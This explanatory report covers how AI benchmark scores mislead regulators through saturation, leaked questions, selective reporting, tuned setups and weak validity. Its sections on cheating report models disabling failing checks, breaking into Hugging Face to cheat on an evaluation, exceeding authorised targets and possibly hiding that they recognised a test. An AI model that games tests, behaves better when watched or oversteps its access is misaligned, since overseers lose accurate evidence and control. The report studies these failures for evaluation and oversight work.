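On 25 March 2026, ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with human players. People can solve every game, but the best AI models scored below 1% in March.

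In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. On 3 September its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which preserves their internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

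In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup of ARC-AGI-3 and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, which Mowshowitz posted the same month, gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore saturated in its adapted setup, but the standard one still leaves some room for higher scores.

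FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, took longer to saturate. When the tier was released in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as 李 (2026) reports in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. Later that month it solved the last remaining problem that no AI model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch had revised the tier between the two scores, so the problems were not identical, but the revision alone cannot explain a change of this size.

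Epoch has since turned to problems that no human has solved. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Such a test should be hard to exhaust, but it is an odd basis for a threshold because nobody knows in advance which questions models can solve.

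### Rules change more slowly

| What | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3: below 1% to 99.9% (adapted setup) | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4: about 5% to 97.6% | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months |
| EU delegated act: wait for objections | Adoption | Entry into force | 3 to 6 months |
| EU AI Act: developers' duties to enforcement | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
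| New York's RAISE Act: signature to effect | December 2025 | January 2027 | 13 months |
| EU AI Act: proposal to entry into force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 40 months |

Delegated acts are the EU's quickest formal way to change the benchmarks it uses to classify models as posing systemic risk. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three. Before that, the Commission needs time to choose a test, consult experts and draft the text. If the Commission had begun work on a threshold for ARC-AGI-3 on the day the test came out, it might well have finished after GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%.

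Delays like this are a good reason to keep benchmarks and scores out of Article 51 itself, but leaving them out means nobody outside the Commission can know in advance which tests will count.

Developers can revise the documents they control more quickly, but the yearly review that the Code of Practice asks for would still have missed the entire period when ARC-AGI-3 was useful on the adapted setup. A review every six months, as Vanschoren proposes, would have been just frequent enough.

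These two tests are extreme cases. By the study's measure, 45.5% of benchmarks more than five years old still separate the top models. Developers put intense effort into puzzles and mathematics and like to advertise the results. The answers are also easy to check automatically, which makes training easier. Tests of dangerous abilities can also go out of date quickly, even though developers have less reason to chase a high score on them, because a model can get better at dangerous tasks simply by getting better at programming or biology. On the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, OpenAI's best score rose from 78.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, to 100% with GPT-6 Astra in September.

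### What saturation does to a threshold

The damage depends on what the threshold is for. Some rules aim to pick out the most advanced models, as the EU's systemic-risk class does. An official writing such a rule might have set the threshold at 85% on ARC-AGI-1, the score ARC Prize required for the grand prize in its competitions. Of the 37 leaderboard entries with a score on that test between June and November 2026, 31 would have cleared it. They include Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 87.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, however, Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. The threshold would put both models in the same class, so it would no longer identify the most advanced ones.

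Raising the threshold does not help for long. On a 500-question test, a model whose true rate is 98.5% will usually score between 97.4% and 99.6%. If the threshold were 99%, luck would decide which models fell under the law, and a single faulty question could change the outcome.

Combining many tests works better than relying on one. Epoch's Capabilities Index merges results from a range of benchmarks into one number, and in September it still separated the leaders, with GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The studies that the Joint Research Centre commissioned take a similar approach. A combined index can stay useful longer than any single benchmark, as long as somebody keeps adding harder ones. But it also hides differences between skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the order reverses on software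 engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167 and Astra 164. An official worried about one particular danger would need the separate scores.

A danger line, by contrast, marks a level of ability that is worrying no matter how many models reach it. Suppose the line is 87% on a test of virus knowledge, as in the invented example in the first section. If every leading model scores 99%, the test can no longer rank them, but it still shows that they are all over the line and need safeguards.

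Once a model reaches a benchmark's maximum score, the benchmark cannot show how much further its abilities extend. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a successor twice as capable would get the same score. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, also lists results from another cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, where GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. Someone who looked only at ExploitBench would see no room for improvement, while the ExploitGym scores suggest that there is still plenty.

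How far a model is past a danger threshold matters because safeguards should be proportionate to the danger. Precautions that suffice for a model slightly past the threshold may be inadequate for one far beyond it. OpenAI's safety policy has more than one level of cyber risk, and 李 reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level. To place a model on a scale like this, evaluators need tests hard enough that models at that level don't reach the maximum score.

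Saturation does the most harm to tests of safe behaviour, because a top score on them counts as a pass. When every model scores 99% or 100%, every developer appears to comply. Customers cannot use the score to choose the safer product, and developers have nothing to gain on the test by improving further.

OpenAI provided an example in September. After the Hugging Face break-in that summer, the company built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI ran it without its normal safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The test can still show whether later models have got worse, but it can't show whether they are better than Astra, because Astra's rate is already zero.

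A model with a measured failure rate of 0% may still fail sometimes. The usual formula for the standard error wrongly gives zero in this case, so statisticians use a different rule. If a model passes all *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, that upper limit is 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures a day for a model that performs a million such tasks daily.

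A test of 300 trials also cannot reliably separate a good model from a much better one. A model that fails once in 1,000 tries has a 74% chance of passing all 300, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 97% chance. Both will usually get a perfect score, even though the first fails ten times as often.

### Perhaps the task is simply solved

Saturation can also be a sign of success. If a benchmark measures a skill properly and every leading model gets nearly everything right, the models have learned the skill. Teachers do not throw out a times-table test because the whole class passes it. Akhtar and colleagues agree that saturation is harmless, even welcome, when it reflects real mastery.

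A test that every model passes can still be enough for some rules. If a regulator wants every model to refuse plainly worded requests for bomb-making instructions, such a test shows that they all meet that minimum. The regulator has no reason to replace it with a harder test just to spread out the scores, because checking a minimum standard doesn't require ranking the models.

High scores can mean that models have mastered a skill or only the kind of question on the test. One way to find out which is to give them a different test of the same ability. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. An official who saw only the first two scores could easily have concluded that working out unfamiliar rules was a solved problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that some of the gap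 was due to the setup, but even three times 7.8% is a poor result. Similarly, the 42.4% score on ExploitGym is a reason not to treat a perfect score on ExploitBench as proof that the skill is solved.

Safety tests have a further problem, because a model hasn't solved one until it also handles rare cases. Multiplying correctly 99.9% of the time is enough to show that a model has learned to multiply, but a model that refuses 99.9% of requests for help with a biological weapon may still be unsafe, since a determined person can ask a thousand times in different words. The few failures that remain near the ceiling therefore matter most, and a fixed list of a few hundred questions is a poor way to find them.

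## How leaked questions, tuned setups and cheating inflate scores

A saturated benchmark often reflects real progress, but a score can also rise without the model becoming more capable or safer. The model may have seen the questions in training, or the developer may have submitted many versions and published the best result. Someone may have tuned the test setup. Some models also cheat, or behave well only when they recognise a test.

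### Leaked questions

Contamination means that test questions or answers are in a model's training data. Developers train models on text from much of the public internet, and most benchmarks are public, so this easily happens by accident. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes. A web crawler can copy the benchmark's own files, or it can copy blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Collections of practice questions for later stages of training may include benchmark items. Some developers add the questions on purpose.

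A few thousand leaked examples are enough to raise a model's scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 13,735 examples that included six benchmarks, each repeated three times. On those benchmarks, the clean copy averaged 42.5% and the contaminated copy averaged 53.3%.

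The surest way to find contamination is to search the training data, but few developers publish theirs. Outsiders can instead check whether a model can recite the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a check on a benchmark of 500 real bugs from public software. GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the problem. This proves that the models had seen those tasks, but it doesn't measure how much that raised their scores.

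Rewriting a test's questions shows roughly how many points leaked questions add to a score. MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark, takes 89 programming tasks from an existing test and changes their requirements or starting code. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped by 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

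These drops are only suggestive. The changed tasks may be harder, and a developer can train a model on similar tasks without using the test. With only 89 tasks, the margin of error on the smaller drop could be as large as 13 points, though comparing the results task by task would narrow it.

The same paper has much stronger evidence about base models, the raw models that developers later train into chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, and let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued with the next questions in the test, including their answers and a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

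When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it went from first to last of four models. Two of the other models lost less than 2 points. ERNIE's corrected score is probably too low, since it could have answered some of the leaked questions correctly anyway. But the method misses any question that a model has seen but doesn't recite word for word.

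Developers usually try to prevent contamination by filtering out training text that matches test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works on Olmo 3, a model with public training data. They looked for reworded equivalents, meaning training examples from which a model could learn to solve a particular test question. They found at least one for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, another programming benchmark. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

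Spiesberger and colleagues then trained several models on data in which about 4 examples in 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate, were reworded questions from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on other MuSR questions, whose equivalents they had left out of the training data. They had found no equivalents of MuSR questions in Olmo's own data, so the experiment shows what this rate of contamination can do but doesn't show that it affected Olmo's published scores. In their wider experiments, the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, which suggests that the models had learned the style of the test more than the skill. As with ARC-AGI-2, keeping the questions secret would not prevent models from learning a test's style.

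The replacement for a leaked benchmark can also be flawed. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Either the checks were too lax, or the model guessed or remembered requirements that the instructions left out.

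### Picking the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the votes into scores. The gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*score B* − *score A*) / 400))

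A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of contests, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few large developers had tested many unreleased versions under anonymous names and had to publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before launching Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The study found no private versions from academic labs. The leaderboard showed none of this, so Singh and colleagues had to collect thousands of contests and work out who had made the anonymous models.

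Every score contains some luck, so the highest of many scores is probably a lucky one. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena says that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. It also points out that the margins of error for the identical copies, roughly 20 points each way, overlap. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can publish the higher of two scores still benefits when they differ only by chance.

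The two sides' estimates of the gain differ widely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for 10 versions in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions after 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

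An 11-point gain is about what luck alone would produce among equally good versions. To gain 50 points, a developer needs versions that voters actually like to different degrees, and new votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model. That's reasonable as long as the votes measure what readers of the ranking care about. Meta had customised the ranked version of Llama 4 "to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly released version to the leaderboard separately.

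Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The paper's two lead authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and LMArena was defending its product. But the basic statistical point does not depend on trusting either side.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit how many private versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can still test several versions and see the results privately. Arena marks the released version's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. This addresses scores that were high by luck in private testing, but readers still cannot tell how many versions a developer discarded.

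### Strong and weak test setups

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one set of software around the model and 99.9% with another. Even when the setup has a much smaller effect, it can exceed the difference between one model and the next. On a benchmark reported by R&D World, GPT-5.5 scored 88.0 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 88.8 working alone, a gain of 0.8 points. GPT-5.6 Sol gained another 3.1 points, reaching 91.9, in a mode that shares the work among several AI agents.

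Both of Sol's scores are genuine, but a company would rather report 91.9 in an advertisement, and 88.8 if the benchmark measured a dangerous ability with a danger threshold of 90. In the second case, officials should want the higher score, because a determined attacker will also look for the tools that get the most out of a model.

Safeguards are part of the setup too. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's testing institute, AISI, describes tests on a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The institute warns that the results do not reflect public use, where safeguards are on. Testing without safeguards shows how much damage a model could do if someone got past them. A second test with safeguards on is needed to judge how hard they are to get past.

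Testers can detect a weak setup by trying better tools and larger budgets. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the model's limit is higher than the score. ARC Prize sensibly publishes results side by side from a standard setup, which makes comparisons fair, and an adapted one, which gives a better idea of what a model can do.

### Models that cheat

Testers say a model cheats when it reaches its goal by a shortcut that the task forbids or was never meant to allow. The word doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone. US AISI, now CAISI, distinguishes between two forms of cheating, looking up a solution and satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task. In one of its tests, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the software fail, but it disabled the check instead.

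Successful cheating had little effect on the scores in those tests, which CAISI described in late 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks by fooling the grader, which is worth 1 percentage point. By June 2026, however, cheating had made one important measurement unusable. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, was trying to find GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated:

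| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Its usual rule may be too strict, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

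To find cheating, testers have to read the record of what the model did, usually with help from another AI model. Asking the model is unreliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tests, and that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI checks records by hand before it publishes a score, and believes its published results include no successful cheating. Checking by hand takes time, which is a problem for an evaluator with only days or weeks before a launch.

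Cheating can also do damage outside the test. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so to cheat on an evaluation.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that there are 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) give these rates:

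| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rate is an average over the scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%. The gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's could therefore result from a single scenario, but the gap between those models and the bottom two is far too large for that. Google's two models also have very different rates, which fits AISI's view that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. AISI found no clear link between cheating and ability.

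These rates may not hold when agents work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

### Models that recognise a test

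A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose it recognises 60% of the prompts in a safety test and refuses all of those, but only 90% of the rest. Its score is 96%. If it recognises no prompts as tests in real use, it will refuse 90% and fail on 10%, two and a half times the 4% failure rate in the test. On a test of dangerous ability, a model could instead perform below its true ability.

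Testers look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test, but these signs are hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, according to the safety group Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that it was in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have noticed less often, or it may have noticed without writing it down. METR saw Sol reasoning about its test environment, so Sol must have noticed at least sometimes.

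METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating was so obvious, because this meant OpenAI's monitoring could catch it. It would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% could therefore be real progress, or partly a result of the model recognising the scenarios. METR credits OpenAI with not penalising models for what they write in their reasoning, since penalties could teach them to hide their intentions. But METR says that tests before release cannot settle the matter without deep access to a company's internal systems.

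### What this means for an official

An official who sees only a score of 88% cannot correct it for any of these faults. They cannot even assume the true figure is lower, because the direction of the error depends on the fault and on what the test is for.

| Fault | Test of dangerous ability | Test of safe behaviour | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Score may be too high, leading to safeguards that the model does not need | An unsafe model may pass | Results on new or rewritten questions |
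| Picking the best attempt | The developer may pick a low score | The developer may pick a high score | The number of versions tested, and a fresh test of the released one |
| Test setup | A weak setup hides the danger | A setup with extra safeguards flatters the public version | Results from the strongest setup and from the version on sale |
| Cheating | Usually too high, though the cheating may itself be a danger | Too high if the grader misses it | The score with cheating counted both ways |
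| Recognising the test | Too low if the model holds back | Too high if the model behaves better than usual | A comparison with records of real use |

The most serious errors make a dangerous model look acceptable. A false alarm costs the developer money and delays the launch, so the developer has a reason to investigate and correct the score. Nobody at the company has a similar incentive to question a score that lets the launch go ahead.

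## Which risks the tests leave out

A benchmark score can be free of leaked questions, lucky picks and cheating and still be useless to an official if none of the questions test for the danger the official is worried about. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how common this is. They had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort all 194,955 questions in six well-known benchmarks by what each one tests.

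The categories came from the EU's Code of Practice, which distinguishes capabilities (what a model can do, such as break into computers) from propensities (what it tends to do, such as make up facts). The study used 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, and a question could fall into several categories or none.

In the average benchmark, 61.6% of the questions tested hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact, and 31.2% tested reliability. None of the 194,955 questions tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research on its own.

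Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the four risks that the Code always requires companies to assess. A question with two labels counts twice in these totals.

| Risk | Labels counted | As a share of all questions | Labels for the dangerous ability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
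| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None for evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

Harmful manipulation looks well covered only because its total includes 104,640 labels for hallucination and 56,249 for social bias. Getting a fact wrong is very different from persuading a voter to give up a correct belief. Most of the 844 labels for loss of control are no more relevant, since they belong to exam questions about ethical theories.

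### How far to trust the count

The choice of benchmarks largely determined the result. Prandi and colleagues began by listing the benchmarks that five large developers reported using. The list includes a biology test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used. The researchers left this test out of the six benchmarks they chose, but included Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the five developers had reported using. They acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests from groups such as METR, but argue that these tests are not part of any public system of accountability. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't support their suggestion that developers are "flying blind".

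The total of 194,955 is also inflated. The study counts 115,700 questions from MMLU, but the test has 14,042. The larger figure equals the test questions plus MMLU's 1,531 validation questions, 285 worked examples and 99,842 "auxiliary training" questions, which its makers took from other datasets for practice. The figure for CommonsenseQA, 10,962, likewise equals its 9,741 training questions plus 1,221 development questions. More than half of the corpus is therefore practice material on which developers don't report scores.

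Removing it would not close the gaps, because risks that had no questions would still have none. Loss of control would account for about 1% of the remaining 85,372 questions, cyberattacks for 2% and weapons for 4%, even if none of the questions on these risks were removed.

Gemini's sorting of the questions may also be unreliable. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and Gemini's labels matched theirs well, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the whole corpus has only 31 questions on cyberattacks, and a sample of 597 has about a one-in-ten chance of containing even one of them, so the check is weak evidence of how well Gemini recognises the rare topics that matter most.

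At least one result is hard to believe. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use abilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of hallucination. The questions are academic, so the first label is probably a mistake. Removing it would lower the share for weapons from 1.7% to 0.8% and widen the gap.

The paper doesn't specify which version of the Code its 22 categories come from, and the Code went through several drafts before the final text of July 2025. The four broad risks match the final text, so the main comparison is still valid even if the detailed list has changed.

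The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's. A company that gave regulators results from only these six benchmarks would be giving them almost no evidence about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and not much about manipulation. General-knowledge exams and common-sense puzzles were not designed to test for those risks. The study does not show that developers fail to test for them in other ways.

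### Whether a test measures what its name says

Counting questions by topic also assumes that a question labelled "hallucination" measures hallucination. Most questions with this label come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counted as hallucination. This would not distinguish a model that can't give the boiling point of bromine from one that invents court cases.

This is a problem of construct validity, because the test may not measure what it is named for. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) break a benchmark into the phenomenon ("mathematical reasoning"), the task that stands in for it (school word problems), the metric (exact matches with the answer key) and the claim based on the result. The argument from the result to the claim can fail at any of these points.

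Psychologists, who developed the idea for personality tests, check validity in several ways. For a test of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, three of them would be:

- **Content validity:** the questions cover all the important parts of the job, including the practical ones.
- **Discriminant validity:** the scores do not simply follow scores on unrelated tests, such as school mathematics.
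- **Predictive validity:** models with high scores really do help people more in a laboratory.

Benchmark designers often don't check whether their tests measure what they claim to. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Definitions were often contested in benchmarks for "alignment", which covers qualities such as harmlessness.

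The choice of questions can also make a test's scores misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator, which uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on it doesn't predict how well a model will handle harder numbers. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the questions came from datasets chosen for convenience, and another 27.0% relied partly on such datasets.

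These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale like the one above). The review covers academic conferences, so it provides little evidence about tests that developers and governments build for their own use.

A test that looks valid can be badly misleading. In the Joint Research Centre's review, Eriksson and colleagues describe an older medical system that seemed very good at finding collapsed lungs in X-rays. It had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition, and its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Although the original score was accurate, a hospital that relied on it would have missed the patients who had not yet been treated.

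### Safety scores that follow general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) checked the discriminant validity of many safety benchmarks, that is, whether they measured safety or just how capable a model was.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general ability. They took its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, put them all on a common scale and added them up with weights:

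ability = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Each *z* is a model's standardised result on one benchmark. Principal components analysis sets the weights *w* to spread the models' overall scores as widely as possible. The overall score captured 70.8% of the variation in the results. The researchers then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A higher score on any safety benchmark means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to behave less safely.

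| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Answering correctly despite stereotypes | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
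| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at about 0.82. By that standard, TruthfulQA was a test of general ability. A developer could train a larger model, do no safety work, and report an improvement in "truthfulness". Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They found developers citing the clear-answer half of BBQ as a safety result, although BBQ's creators had meant that half as a point of comparison.

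A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability may still be relevant to safety. More knowledgeable models may really repeat fewer myths, which benefits users whatever the cause. But a higher score is poor evidence of any special effort by the developer, or of progress on dangers that do not shrink as models improve. On the sycophancy test, for example, the more capable models behaved worse.

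The individual correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 26 models. The 95% interval is about 0.6 to 0.9 for TruthfulQA and about −0.7 to 0 for ambiguous BBQ questions. The models ranged from very small to fairly large, which tends to raise such correlations, and all of them are now obsolete.

More recent evidence suggests that tests of behaviour can measure something separate from ability. For example, the cheating rates that AISI and Gray Swan measured did not simply rise or fall with ability. Individual improvements are still hard to interpret, however. GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised targets far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is also more capable, so the scores alone cannot show how much of the improvement came from safety training.

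If officials chose a test like TruthfulQA for the safety half of Vanschoren's "dual trigger", it would mostly flag weak models, which are the least likely to be dangerous. They would first need to check how closely scores on each candidate test track general ability, as Ren and colleagues recommend, and repeat the check as models change.

### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether this ability would help beginners in the lab. The trial directly tests the benchmarks' predictive validity, which is how well their scores predict practical help.

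The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters off.

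The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the final product. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

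This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded in either group. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with success this rare, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

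The partial results favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It still makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely.

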